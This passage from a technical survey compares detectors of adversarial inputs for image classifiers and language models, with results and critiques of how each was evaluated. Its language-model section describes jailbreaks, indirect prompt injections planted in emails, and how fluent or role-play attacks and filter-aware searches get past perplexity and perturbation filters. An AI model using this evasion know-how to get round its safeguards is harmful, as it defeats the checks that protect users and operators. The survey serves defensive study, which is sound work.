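where the zᵢ are selected clean examples, the αᵢ are their weights, and k is a similarity that falls with distance. Training sets ρ so that nearly all clean examples score above zero. An input far from all of them has a sum near zero and a negative score.

NIC applies these models to the activations within each layer (the value channel) and to the step from one layer to the next (the provenance channel). For the provenance channel, it attaches a small classifier to each layer and fits a one-class model to the pairs of predictions from neighbouring layers. On clean images, the prediction might often move from "cat" to "lynx" between two layers but almost never from "cat" to "truck". An attack could therefore produce an unusual step between layers even if the activations within each layer look ordinary. A final one-class model combines the two channels.

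Deep neural rejection (DNR) also uses support vector machines, but trains them to tell the classes apart. The machines use a similarity measure that falls towards zero with distance, so an input far from all the training images gets a low score for every class. An ordinary softmax layer can be very confident about such an input.

Selective and feature-based adversarial detection (SFAD) adds classifiers to the last few layers of a network and lets them abstain from making a prediction. It flags an input if these classifiers abstain, their confidence is too low or their prediction differs from the original network's. NIC, DNR and SFAD all train on clean data alone. Aldahdooh and colleagues compared eight detectors, including NIC and SFAD.

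### Training the features to separate the classes

A network's hidden layers exist to support its final prediction, and their activations don't necessarily form neat clusters that suit a detector. U-CAN, the method in *Pulling Back the Curtain*, adds small trainable blocks that rearrange the activations and leaves the classifier unchanged.

1. Attach a block to each of 12 to 16 layers, depending on the network.
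2. In each block, combine the layer's channels, average them over the image and scale the result to length 1. Each image becomes a point on a sphere.
3. Train the blocks on clean images so that each class gathers around its own centre.
4. Measure how well each layer separates the classes on clean validation images, and keep the layers from a chosen depth onwards.
5. Pass the new features to an existing detector, such as deep k-NN or DNR.

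The third step uses ArcFace, a training method from face recognition. If θⱼ is the angle between an image's point and the centre of class j, the probability of the true class y is

P(y | x) = exp(s · cos(θ_y + m)) / [exp(s · cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ exp(s · cos θⱼ)]

where the sum covers the other classes, s is a scaling factor and m is a margin. The margin makes the true centre count as further away than it is. Suppose an image lies 40° from the "cat" centre and 70° from the "dog" centre. Without a margin, "cat" would win comfortably. With a margin of 30°, the two tie at 70°, so training keeps pulling the image towards the other cats. Tight clusters should then make a small displacement by an attacker easier to notice.

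The experiments used three datasets: CIFAR-10, six classes from ImageNet, and a collection of photographs of 45 kinds of mammal. Each dataset had three classifiers, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and the transformer ViT-B/16. The table gives the average F1 score over these nine combinations, with a budget of 16 brightness levels. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the precision, which is the share of flagged images that are adversarial.

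| Detector | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 85.8% | 85.9% | 64.8% |
| Deep k-NN | 77.8% | 87.7% | 80.9% |
| DNR | 69.3% | 78.8% | 78.3% |
| U-CAN with deep k-NN | 83.0% | 93.3% | 85.8% |
| U-CAN with DNR | 84.6% | 95.5% | 88.6% |

On the transformer, DNR was hardly better than a detector that flags every image. Its scores were all between 66.4% and 69.0%. If half the images are adversarial, flagging everything gives a detection rate of 100% and a precision of 50%, which is an F1 of 66.7%. But on two of the three ResNet-50 classifiers, DNR scored at least 97% on PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack.

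U-CAN raised DNR's scores on the transformer to between 83.5% and 99.4%, but it made DNR worse in several cases where DNR already worked well. On the VGG-16 classifier for ImageNet, the score fell from 99.1% to 90.4% for Carlini and Wagner's attack and from 98.6% to 80.0% for AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The averages therefore rose because U-CAN fixed cases where DNR had failed.

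Feature squeezing's average is also misleadingly low. The method scored 11.2% and 2.7% in two of the tests with Carlini and Wagner's attack, but a low enough threshold would have given at least 66.7% in each. The search for the best threshold evidently didn't go that low. Replacing those two scores with 66.7% would raise the average from 64.8% to about 78%, which is much closer to both versions of U-CAN but still below them.

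U-CAN's training and its choice of layers use only clean images, but the reported scores depend on attack data. The experimenters chose the threshold with the highest F1 for each combination of detector, attack, classifier and dataset. An operator who doesn't know the attack can't choose the threshold this way and would get a lower score. The attackers in these tests were also unaware of the detector.

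A detector can also depend on attack data through the choice of activations. Some designers fit a density model to clean images but choose the hidden units by running FGSM and keeping those that react most.

### Sudden changes between layers

Instead of looking for unusual activations at each layer, Yun and colleagues look for layers where an attack's effect suddenly grows. They first compared clean images with altered copies. For each layer k, they measured how far the activations zₖ moved, divided by the number of activations Dₖ, and then how much this change grew at the next layer:

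dₖ = ‖zₖ(x′) − zₖ(x)‖² / Dₖ and Aₖ = dₖ₊₁ / dₖ

A small constant in the second denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose the changes at five successive layers are 0.010, 0.012, 0.015, 0.300 and 0.330. The growth factors are then 1.2, 1.25, 20 and 1.1, and the factor of 20 makes up about 85% of their sum.

Yun and colleagues found this pattern in most attacks. For each step, they set a limit three standard deviations above the mean for harmless changes (cropping, mirroring and random noise). Across 12 combinations of dataset and network, 88% of attacked images exceeded the limit at one or more steps, compared with 4% of harmlessly altered images. The largest growth factor for an attacked image made up 70% of the total on average.

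A detector can't compute these growth factors, because it doesn't have the clean original. Yun and colleagues therefore use two scores that need only the image being tested.

The first is recovery testing. Small networks learn, from clean images, to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last layer. On a clean image, the layers fit together and the errors are fairly even. If an attack causes a jump partway through the network, the last layer no longer matches the earlier ones, and some errors should become much larger. With n reconstructed layers and errors e₁ to eₙ, the score is

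RT(x) = [log n − H(softmax(e))] · log(mean error)

where H is entropy. The first factor is zero when all the errors are equal and grows as they become concentrated in a few layers. Four errors of 1 give a score of 0. If one of them rises to 7, the first factor is 1.33, the second is log 2.5 ≈ 0.92, and the score is 1.22.

Recovery testing can't cover the final prediction, since no later layer exists from which to reconstruct it. The second score, logit-layer testing, fills this gap with a few learned transformations of the image. Training on clean images looks for transformations that change the hidden activations as much as possible while leaving the prediction alone. For a new image, the score is the average of

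log(H(f(x)) · change in prediction / change in activations)

over the transformations, where H(f(x)) is the entropy of the original prediction. The score is high if the prediction changes a lot for a given change in the activations, or if the classifier was uncertain to begin with.

The change in prediction contributes least to this score. Removing it lowered the average AUC over five attacks by 4 points, while removing the entropy or the change in activations lowered the average by 17 or 18 points. Without the entropy, the AUC for PGD fell from 0.99 to 0.59.

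Yun and colleagues combine the two scores by converting each to a position on a standard bell curve, based on its rank among clean images, and then adding the squares of the two positions. An image at the 97.7th percentile on one score and the 50th on the other gets 2² + 0² = 4. Squaring also gives a high result to an image with an unusually low score, such as one whose layers fit together atypically.

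On CIFAR-10, recovery testing had an AUC above 0.99 for FGSM, AutoAttack and Carlini and Wagner's attack, but only 0.85 for Square Attack. Logit-layer testing reached 0.97 on Square Attack, and the combined score reached 0.96. On ImageNet, the combined score reached 0.98 for FGSM and almost 1.00 for PGD, but 0.91 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, slightly below either score alone. The method also works on a transformer, though less well for some attacks. On CIFAR-100, the AUC was 0.88 for FGSM and 0.85 for PGD.

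Some of the reported results are hard to reconcile. The combined score's AUC for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 was 0.9999, but in a separate analysis with the same network, the detector caught 89% of AutoAttack examples at a 5% false positive rate and only 94% at a 50% rate. A detector that misses 6% of attacks while flagging half of all clean images can't have an AUC above 0.97. An operator would do better to plan with the lower figures.

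Yun and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the whole system. They counted an attacked image as handled if the classifier labelled it correctly or the detector flagged it. With a budget of 8 brightness levels and a 5% false positive rate, the system handled only 21% to 23% of images under a PGD attack that also lowered the detection score. At a 25% false positive rate, it handled between 44% and 54%. Pairing the detector with a classifier trained on adversarial examples raised the share to 93% at a 5% false positive rate, but such a system is no longer trained on clean data alone.

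The reconstruction networks, the transformations, the ranking and the threshold all use only clean images. The designer also has to choose the layer at which each score starts, and Yun and colleagues used attack data to compare the options, judging each by its AUC. Using the same starting layer for both scores, instead of the best one for each, lowered the average AUC by 0.8 to 1.3 points, so the choice matters little on average. For PGD, the drop was as large as 3.6 points.

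### Testing a batch instead of one image

A single attacked image may look only slightly unusual, but 50 images that are all slightly unusual in the same way are easier to detect. A two-sample test uses this by estimating whether two sets of data could have come from the same source. For attack detection, the first set contains known clean images and the second is a batch of recent inputs.

The test needs a statistic that measures how different the two sets are, and a threshold for it. A permutation test can find the threshold without any attacks.

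1. Compute the statistic for the clean set and the batch.
2. Pool all the images, divide them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and compute the statistic again.
3. Repeat the random division many times.
4. Flag the batch if the original statistic is larger than 95% of the random ones.

If the batch is clean, the original division is just another random one, so the false alarm rate is at most about 5%.

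Suppose three clean images have values of 1, 2 and 3 on some measure, and three new ones have 7, 8 and 9. The means differ by 6. There are 20 ways to divide six numbers into two groups of three, and two of them give a difference that large. The chance of such a result without an attack is therefore 10%, too high for a 5% test, even though the groups don't overlap. With four images in each group there are 70 divisions, and the chance falls to 3%.

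Earlier batch detectors mostly used the maximum mean discrepancy, which Zhang and colleagues also used to compare diffusion scores. It mainly measures whether the average position of the data has moved. Zhou and colleagues found that clean and attacked batches often had similar values on this measure but clearly different spreads. Their detector, USAD, uses two statistics that measure spread instead.

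The first, variance discrepancy, compares how widely features in the network's second-to-last layer are scattered for clean images and for the batch being tested. The variance of each set is the average similarity of an image to itself minus the average similarity between different images. With the similarity function that Zhou and colleagues use, an image's similarity to itself is always 1. If the average similarity between different images is 0.6 in the clean set and 0.3 in the batch, the variances are 0.4 and 0.7. The statistic is the squared difference, (0.4 − 0.7)² = 0.09, so a batch can stand out by being either more scattered or more tightly clustered than the clean images.

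The second statistic, perturbation-based covariance discrepancy, measures how features respond to noise. To compute it, USAD adds random noise to each image several times, records how the features vary together across the noisy copies, and compares these patterns between the two sets. Attacked images often lie close to a border between classes, so their features should be less stable than those of clean images. USAD then combines the two statistics, accounting for how much each varies among clean batches and how strongly they are correlated there.

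The table shows how often each method flagged batches containing only PGD examples. The classifier was a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the budget was 4 brightness levels, and the target false alarm rate was 5%. SAMMD is an earlier detector that applies the maximum mean discrepancy to the network's features.

| Images in the batch | SAMMD | Noise response only | Variance only | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
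| 10 | 29% | 49% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 49% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 65% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 83% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Real traffic would rarely consist only of attacks. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tested batches of 50 that contained some clean images.

| Clean images in the batch | SAMMD | Noise response only | Variance only | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
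| 40% | 34% | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 20% | 14% | 100% | 90% |
| 80% | 5% | 7% | 78% | 35% |
| 100% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 4% |

USAD detected batches of ten attacked images every time, but detected batches of ten mixed with 40 clean images only 35% of the time. The variance statistic alone did much better on these mixed batches, because the noise response carried almost no signal there and weakened the combined test. An attacker who sends one altered image among thousands of ordinary ones would probably evade all of these tests. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that detecting a low share of attacked images requires much larger batches.

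Combining the statistics helps more against informed attackers. When the attacker tried to lower the statistic in use, the detection rate on batches of ten fell from 100% to 19% for the variance test and from 49% to 39% for the noise test. USAD, which combines the statistics, still flagged 82% of the batches of ten and nearly all batches of 20. To evade it, the attacker has to make both the spread and the noise response look normal for every image in the batch. But an informed attacker can also freely dilute the batch with clean images.

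With a 5% false alarm rate, USAD raises one false alarm every 20 clean batches. At 50 images per batch, that is one per 1,000 clean images, compared with 50 for a single-image detector with the same rate. However, each USAD alarm covers all 50 images in a batch and doesn't identify which of them are suspicious. Zhou and colleagues suggest ranking the images by how much each contributes to the statistics, but the guarantee on false alarms applies only to whole batches.

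USAD needs no training on attacks, and it sets its threshold by shuffling the available images. Its design still reflects knowledge of attacks, since Zhou and colleagues chose to measure spread because it differs between attacked and clean images. Like any calibration set, the clean set must also match the images the detector will receive.

### Comparing an image with descriptions of damage

All the detectors so far in this section need the classifier's internal activations. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses CLIP, a separate network that converts both images and text into vectors, so that a picture of a dog and the words "a dog" point in similar directions. Krakover and colleagues found that small adversarial changes shift an image's CLIP vector, even when the attacker designed them for another network.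 Their detector, A4D, uses text to measure this shift.

1. Write ten descriptions of damaged images, such as "An image with corrupted pixels" and "An image that contains tampering".
2. Compute how similar each of 200 clean images is to each description, and rescale the results so that every description has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Find the combination of the ten similarities that varies most among the clean images. This is their first principal component, v₁.
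4. For a new image, compute and rescale the same ten similarities, u, and use u · v₁ as the detection score.

"Zero-shot" means the method doesn't retrain CLIP for the task. The descriptions do better than a simpler approach, which scored an image by how close its vector was to where strongly attacked images end up. That approach had an AUC of 0.94 for FGSM but only 0.66 for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

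The table shows the range of AUCs over four classifiers on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Attacks with a fixed budget could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels. The last column shows a conventional wavelet-based estimate of image noise, which uses neither CLIP nor the classifier.

| Attack | A4D | Wavelet noise estimate |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.94–1.00 | 0.94–1.00 |
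| PGD | 0.95–1.00 | 0.87–0.97 |
| AutoAttack | 0.97–1.00 | 0.88–0.98 |
| BIM | 0.83–0.99 | 0.70–0.90 |
| Square Attack | 0.94–0.98 | 0.57–0.70 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.63–0.86 | 0.50–0.51 |
| DeepFool | 0.63–0.86 | 0.50–0.51 |

For FGSM, CLIP adds little to an ordinary measurement of noise. Its advantage is clearer for Square Attack, whose coloured squares don't look like fine noise, and for DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which search for minimal changes. These last two are still the hardest to detect. Krakover and colleagues found that the pixels they alter tend to follow the edges of objects, while changes from most of the other attacks resemble random noise.

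This is nearly the opposite of feature squeezing's original results, which were good on Carlini and Wagner's attack and poor on FGSM for photographs, so the two detectors might complement each other.

Krakover and colleagues used attacks to design A4D, although they describe it as independent of the attack. They picked the ten descriptions by hand, based on how well the descriptions worked on validation images. The choice mattered because the obvious description, "A noisy image", hardly separated clean images from attacked ones. They also used a validation set that included attacked images to compare four ways of combining the similarities, and kept the principal component because it had the highest average AUC.

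The validation results for that choice, on a transformer called DeiT-Small, are identical to that classifier's results in the main comparison. So for DeiT-Small, at least, the reported performance doesn't come from a separate test. This choice probably has a small effect, because taking the maximum instead gave an average AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.925. Choosing the descriptions could have a larger effect.

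## How do these methods work on text prompts?

Large language models, which power chatbots, are also subject to adversarial inputs. In a jailbreak, an attacker words a prompt so that the model produces something it was trained to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will later read for a user. As in several methods for detecting adversarial images, a detector can measure how probable a prompt is, compare the model's responses to altered copies of it, or look for unusual hidden activations.

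The perturbation budget doesn't work as well for text. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out that people don't check the inputs to a language model, so an attacker gains little by making a change hard to notice. The attack can be a string of nonsense added to a request, or a complete rewording of it. Jain and colleagues suggest limiting the attacker's computing power instead, because an automated search for a nonsense string takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image.

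### Perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates the probability of each token from the ones before it. PixelDefend's PixelCNN does the same with the pixel values of an image. Perplexity summarises these probabilities for a text x of t tokens:

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. If the last token is instead a strange one with a probability of 1/80,000, the perplexity rises to 40.

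A perplexity filter flags a prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. It is the text version of a likelihood test. The base-2 logarithm of perplexity is the number of bits per token, which is similar to bits per dimension for an image.

A strange passage in a long prompt can have little effect on the prompt's overall perplexity. For example, one strange token might raise the perplexity of a 40-token prompt only from 4 to about 5. A windowed filter therefore splits the prompt into short stretches, computes the perplexity of each, and uses the highest value as the detection score.

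Jain and colleagues tested both versions against Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated attack that appends 20 tokens of gibberish to a harmful request. They used the model under attack to compute perplexity, and set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. This calibration needed no adversarial strings, but it also lets a plainly worded request for bomb-making instructions pass the filter. The filter checks for tampering, so the model still has to refuse the harmful request.

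*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes a similar test at Google DeepMind. The researchers planted attacks in emails that Gemini 1.5 retrieved for a user, and used harmless emails to set the detection threshold. The table gives their results for Beam Search, an attack that also produces gibberish.

| Test | Attacks flagged | Ordinary text flagged |
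|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, whole prompt | 99–100% | 6.3% of instructions |
| Jain and colleagues, windows of 10 tokens | 100% | 8.9% of instructions |
| Shi and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 75% | 0% of emails |
| Shi and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68% | 1% of emails |

The filter works well on gibberish and adds little computation because the model already computes the token probabilities. Jain and colleagues average their false positive rates over five models, but the windowed filter's rate ranged from 2.5% on one model to 16% on another. They call refusing one in ten ordinary requests untenable and suggest passing flagged prompts to another defence instead.

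Jain and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the filter and searched for strings with low perplexity. These attacks could get past the whole-prompt filter almost every time, but only about 20% got past the windowed filter, and those worked little better than the harmful request alone. An image attacker can usually evade detection and still succeed, because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, whereas a token can only be swapped for another token. They limited their conclusion about text attacks to the search methods of 2023.

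### Code, rare languages and typing errors

Ordinary text can have a very high perplexity. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example using GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in which "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 and "This film is goodd" has a perplexity of 1,045.

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) found that a perplexity threshold of about 1,000 worked best for a filter based on GPT-2. At that threshold, one extra letter would have triggered an alarm. They compared about 1,400 GCG prompts with about 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times as high as those of the attacks. These were mostly single words or short phrases containing code, mathematics, misspellings, odd symbols or languages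 other than English.

Alon and Kamfonas's filter nevertheless had a low overall false positive rate. They report F2 scores, which combine precision with the detection rate and give more weight to the detection rate. The score of 87.2% at a threshold of 1,000 and the size of the test set together imply that the filter flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts. But most of those prompts were English questions and instructions. The same threshold could produce a much higher false positive rate in a service for programmers, or for speakers of a language that the scoring model handles poorly.

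The choice of scoring model matters. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to recognise machine-written text, found that for languages other than English, GPT-2 gives weaker and less stable probabilities than a model with more varied training data. Perplexities from different language models are not comparable, as *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out, so an engineer who changes models can't simply keep the old threshold.

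Shi and colleagues warn of the same problem with code, web addresses and mathematics, and doubt that one threshold and one window size can suit prompts on every topic. They measured their false positive rate of 0% to 1% only on emails.

Alon and Kamfonas reduced false alarms by also using prompt length. GCG prompts are long because they contain a full request plus a suffix, while many of the harmless prompts with extreme perplexities were very short. The two-feature detector raised the F2 score to 94.2% and caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks. However, it is supervised, since it learned its boundary from GCG examples. They also used labelled attacks to choose the plain threshold of 1,000, by searching for the best F2 score.

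### Attacks with normal perplexity

Alon and Kamfonas's detector missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in its test set. These jailbreaks were fluent, and their perplexities were similar to those of ordinary prompts. Shi and colleagues' filter also performed poorly against human-readable attacks.

Newer automated attacks can also produce fluent text. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), an attack called BEAST raised the average perplexity of only 9 of 21 prompts, and the highest perplexity of only 2 of them. Perplexity varied so much from prompt to prompt that any threshold would have missed many attacks or caused many false alarms.

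In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested a windowed perplexity filter on six models, including newer ones such as Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and Phi-4. They collected 100 jailbreaks that rely on meaning, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios. The filter flagged none of them on any model at any of five thresholds. Pratap and colleagues count this as zero detections in 3,000 records, but the records all come from the same 100 prompts. Four of the six models refused every jailbreak without any filter. Pratap and colleagues did not measure false alarms on ordinary prompts.

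The order of the tokens may still reveal an adversarial prompt when whole-prompt perplexity is normal. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for the point in a prompt where the model's uncertainty changes. Their detector, CPD, measures this uncertainty before each token as the entropy Hₜ of the model's prediction.

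1. Compute the entropies for the system prompt, the fixed instructions that the operator places before every user's message. Take their median μ and a robust measure of their spread σ.
2. Convert the entropy at each token of the user's message to Zₜ = (Hₜ − μ) / σ.
3. Keep a running total that can't fall below zero: Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ).
4. Flag the prompt if the total reaches the threshold.

Suppose the values of Z for five tokens are 0.2, −0.4, 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2. The total goes from 0.2 to 0, then to 1.8, 3.8 and 6.0. With a threshold of 5, the detector raises an alarm at the fifth token. The total was last at zero after the second token, so the detector estimates that the suspicious part began at the third. Unlike a single surprising word, which adds to the total only once, an adversarial suffix can keep adding to it.

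Alshaalan and Rodrigues designed their test to be hard for perplexity filters. They used 1,012 attacks from five families and 1,012 harmless prompts with a similar range of perplexities to the fluent attacks. Half of the harmless prompts came from a multilingual collection. On six models, whole-prompt perplexity had an AUC of 0.46 to 0.51, which is no better than guessing. The best windowed filter for each model reached 0.77 to 0.91, and CPD reached 0.82 to 0.91.

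Detectors with those AUCs still raise many false alarms. On LLaMA-2-7B, at the threshold with the best F1 score, 20% of CPD's alarms were for harmless prompts, compared with 34% for a windowed filter with 15-token windows. These figures and the F1 scores imply that CPD flagged about 22% of the harmless prompts and the windowed filter about 42%. Ordinary traffic would contain fewer harmless prompts this difficult. The thresholds were set using labelled attacks, although the detector itself needs no training.

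The running total accounts for most of CPD's advantage. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues replaced entropy with each token's negative log-probability, which perplexity averages, the F1 score on LLaMA-2-7B rose from 0.82 to 0.87. All six models were from older families (LLaMA-2, Vicuna and Qwen2.5). Every attack was a suffix, so the results don't extend to role-play attacks.

### Comparing responses to altered prompts

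The text version of feature squeezing alters a prompt and checks whether the response changes. *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a small edit to an attack may turn a harmful answer into a refusal, while small edits to an ordinary question leave the answer much the same.

1. Make eight altered copies of the prompt. For each copy, randomly choose between inserting punctuation, inserting a "[Mask]" marker at random places (more often in sentences that contain the prompt's most frequent words), and translating the prompt into another language and back.
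2. Get the model's response to each copy, and convert each response to a vector by averaging its word vectors.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of responses. This gives an 8 × 8 table.
4. Divide each row by its sum, so that it has the form of a probability distribution.
5. Compute the KL divergence between every pair of rows, and flag the prompt if any value reaches 0.02.
6. Flag the prompt in any case if every response is a refusal.

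The KL divergence here compares how similar two responses are to each response in the set, rather than comparing the model's predictions or the responses directly. Suppose there are only three responses. Two are harmful answers with a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and the third is a refusal with a similarity of 0.5 to each of them. The rows of the similarity matrix are (1, 0.95, 0.5), (0.95, 1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 1), which normalize to (0.41, 0.39, 0.20), (0.39, 0.41, 0.20) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.50). The divergence is about 0.001 between the two harmful answers and 0.22 between the refusal and the first answer, so the detector flags the prompt.

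When seven of the eight responses are identical, a threshold of 0.02 means that the eighth triggers an alarm if its similarity to them falls below about 0.75. In this simple case, a designer could therefore get much the same result by setting a minimum similarity, without KL divergence.

Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard on GPT-3.5 with 4,000 successful text attacks (jailbreaks and prompt injections) and 6,000 ordinary prompts. It caught 86.1% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 13.8% of the ordinary prompts. Some false alarms came from open-ended prompts, such as a request for names for a friendly chat group, because the model answers them differently each time. Using more copies of each prompt caught more attacks but also made it more likely that one answer to a harmless prompt would differ enough in wording to cause a false alarm.

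The edits can also change what a harmless prompt means. Changing one word can alter a question, whereas an edited photograph of a dog usually still shows a dog. JailGuard wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary prompts when it used only synonym replacement, and 21% when it used only translation.

JailGuard trains no classifier, but its configuration depends heavily on examples of attacks. Zhang and colleagues used 70% of their labelled data to choose the three kinds of edit, their probabilities and the threshold. Their reported results cover the whole dataset, including that 70%. They recommend retuning these settings for each system.

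Their comparison also shows that a perplexity filter can block most ordinary prompts if its threshold doesn't suit the traffic. They took the threshold from AdvBench, following Jain and colleagues' procedure, and the filter caught 99.4% of attacks but let through only 5.8% of ordinary prompts. In Jain and colleagues' own test, the windowed filter let through 91% of ordinary prompts.

JailGuard did less well in a later comparison on prompts that combine images and text. *SelfGuard* (Jing, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall AUC of 0.48 for JailGuard, slightly worse than guessing. Its AUC was 0.80 on one of the three benchmarks and close to 0.5 on the other two.

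These methods assume that attacks are fragile, which may be their weak point. Pratap and colleagues tested SmoothLLM, a related defence that makes ten copies of a prompt with random character changes and takes a majority vote over the responses. It didn't reduce the success rate of their role-play jailbreaks, which was 15% with the defence and 13% without it, because changing a few letters doesn't change the story. On Phi-4 the success rate rose from 24% to 38%, which Pratap and colleagues attribute to the defence. But the rate on Phi-4 fell to 11% with the perplexity filter, which flagged nothing, so differences of this size can arise even when a defence has no effect.

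JailGuard can alter such a prompt in more ways than SmoothLLM, and it raises an alarm if even one of eight responses is odd. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, translation alone caught 90% of attacks based on role-play templates. The drawbacks are JailGuard's higher false positive rate and the eight extra responses it needs per prompt. These responses take one or two seconds if the system generates them together and cost about one US cent at GPT-3.5's prices.

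### Hidden activations and artificial attacks

A fluent jailbreak may still produce unusual activations inside the model. FrameShield, a detector in *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026), separates a prompt's goal from its framing and looks for anomalies in the framing. For example, a user who asks for a dangerous recipe directly and one who asks for it as part of a story have the same goal but use different framing.

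FrameShield extracts the framing part of the activations for about 1,200 harmless prompts to model ordinary framing. It rescales these activations so that directions with a wide natural spread don't dominate, then finds a subspace that describes them. The detection score for a new prompt is the length of the part of its framing activations that lies outside this subspace. In a simplified case where ordinary prompts vary only in the first two of three directions, a prompt at (3, 4, 2) would score 2, because only the third coordinate lies outside the subspace.

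One version, FrameShield-Last, always uses the model's final layer. Another, FrameShield-Crit, uses the layer that best separates harmless prompts from harmful ones, and detects attacks more accurately in most cases. FrameShield-Crit needs harmful examples to choose this layer, even though it fits the subspace on harmless prompts alone.

Jing and colleagues train their detector, SelfGuard, on artificial attacks. SelfGuard starts with harmless pairs of images and text and alters them by mismatching the image and the text, inserting a harmful concept, or adding a template that changes how the request is presented. It then learns to tell the altered pairs from the originals. This removes the need to collect real jailbreaks, but the designers still have to decide in advance what jailbreaks look like and supply a list of harmful concepts, so SelfGuard lies between the unsupervised and supervised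 approaches.

### What deployed systems use

Published accounts suggest that deployed systems rely mainly on trained classifiers and the model's own safety training, with perplexity as a possible extra check. Zhang and colleagues say that language-model systems commonly use commercial content detectors such as Microsoft's Azure service, which use rules and trained models. Alshaalan and Rodrigues say that Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to classify prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, is widely used. This evidence is indirect because companies seldom publish a full list of their filters.

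Such classifiers classify requests by whether they are harmful, so fluent wording doesn't automatically get past them. But they make mistakes on unusual traffic. Shi and colleagues used ShieldGemma, a content-moderation model, to look for prompt injections in emails. It wrongly flagged 31% of harmless cases with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 82% with Flash, far more than the perplexity filter. Shi and colleagues suspect this happened because the harmless emails were spam, which resembles what ShieldGemma was trained to flag, and because they had not trained it for prompt injections. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 itself on attacks, and Shi and colleagues recommend several layers of defence around it.

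An unsupervised filter can reduce the number of prompts a classifier has to check. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this on a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4% of them attacks, by sending a prompt to Llama Guard only if CPD flagged it. With the first version of Llama Guard, this avoided 42% of the calls, which took about half a second each. The F1 score was 0.82, compared with 0.81 for Llama Guard alone. But prompts that CPD doesn't flag never reach the classifier, so this arrangement would be risky against role-play jailbreaks, which CPD was not designed to catch.

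People who run open models on their own computers may have neither kind of filter. Pratap and colleagues note that models run through Ollama, a popular program for this purpose, lack the moderation that companies add to their online services.

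## What does it cost to configure these detectors?

To configure a detector, an engineer chooses its parts (such as a transformation, a hidden layer or a generative model), trains any that need training, and sets the threshold. The detector then takes time to run on every input, and the engineer has to repeat some of the work whenever the classifier or the data change. A detector can be undemanding in some of these respects and demanding in others. Feature squeezing needs no training, for instance, but squeezers that suit one dataset can be useless on another.

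### Choosing the squeezers

Xu and colleagues tried four squeezers on MNIST and eleven on each of the two photograph datasets. The table lists some of the thresholds, all set to allow at most 5% false positives, with detection rates in brackets.

| Squeezer | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 1 bit | 0.0005 (90%) | 1.9997 (1%) | 1.9942 (8%) |
| Rounding to 2 bits | 0.0002 (66%) | 1.9967 (2%) | 1.9512 (29%) |
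| Rounding to 3 bits | not run | 1.7822 (41%) | 1.4417 (75%) |
| Rounding to 5 bits | not run | 0.3301 (31%) | 0.3528 (61%) |
| 2×2 median filter | 0.0029 (87%) | 1.1296 (84%) | 1.1472 (82%) |
| 3×3 median filter | 0.0390 (78%) | 1.9431 (49%) | 1.6615 (75%) |
| Non-local means, 11-3-4 | not run | 0.7537 (55%) | 1.0387 (75%) |
| Best combination | 0.0029 (98%) | 1.1402 (85%) | 1.2128 (86%) |

Rounding to 1 bit needs a threshold about 4,000 times as high on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST. An engineer could rule out 1-bit rounding for CIFAR-10 without seeing any attacks, because an attacked image could barely exceed such a high threshold.

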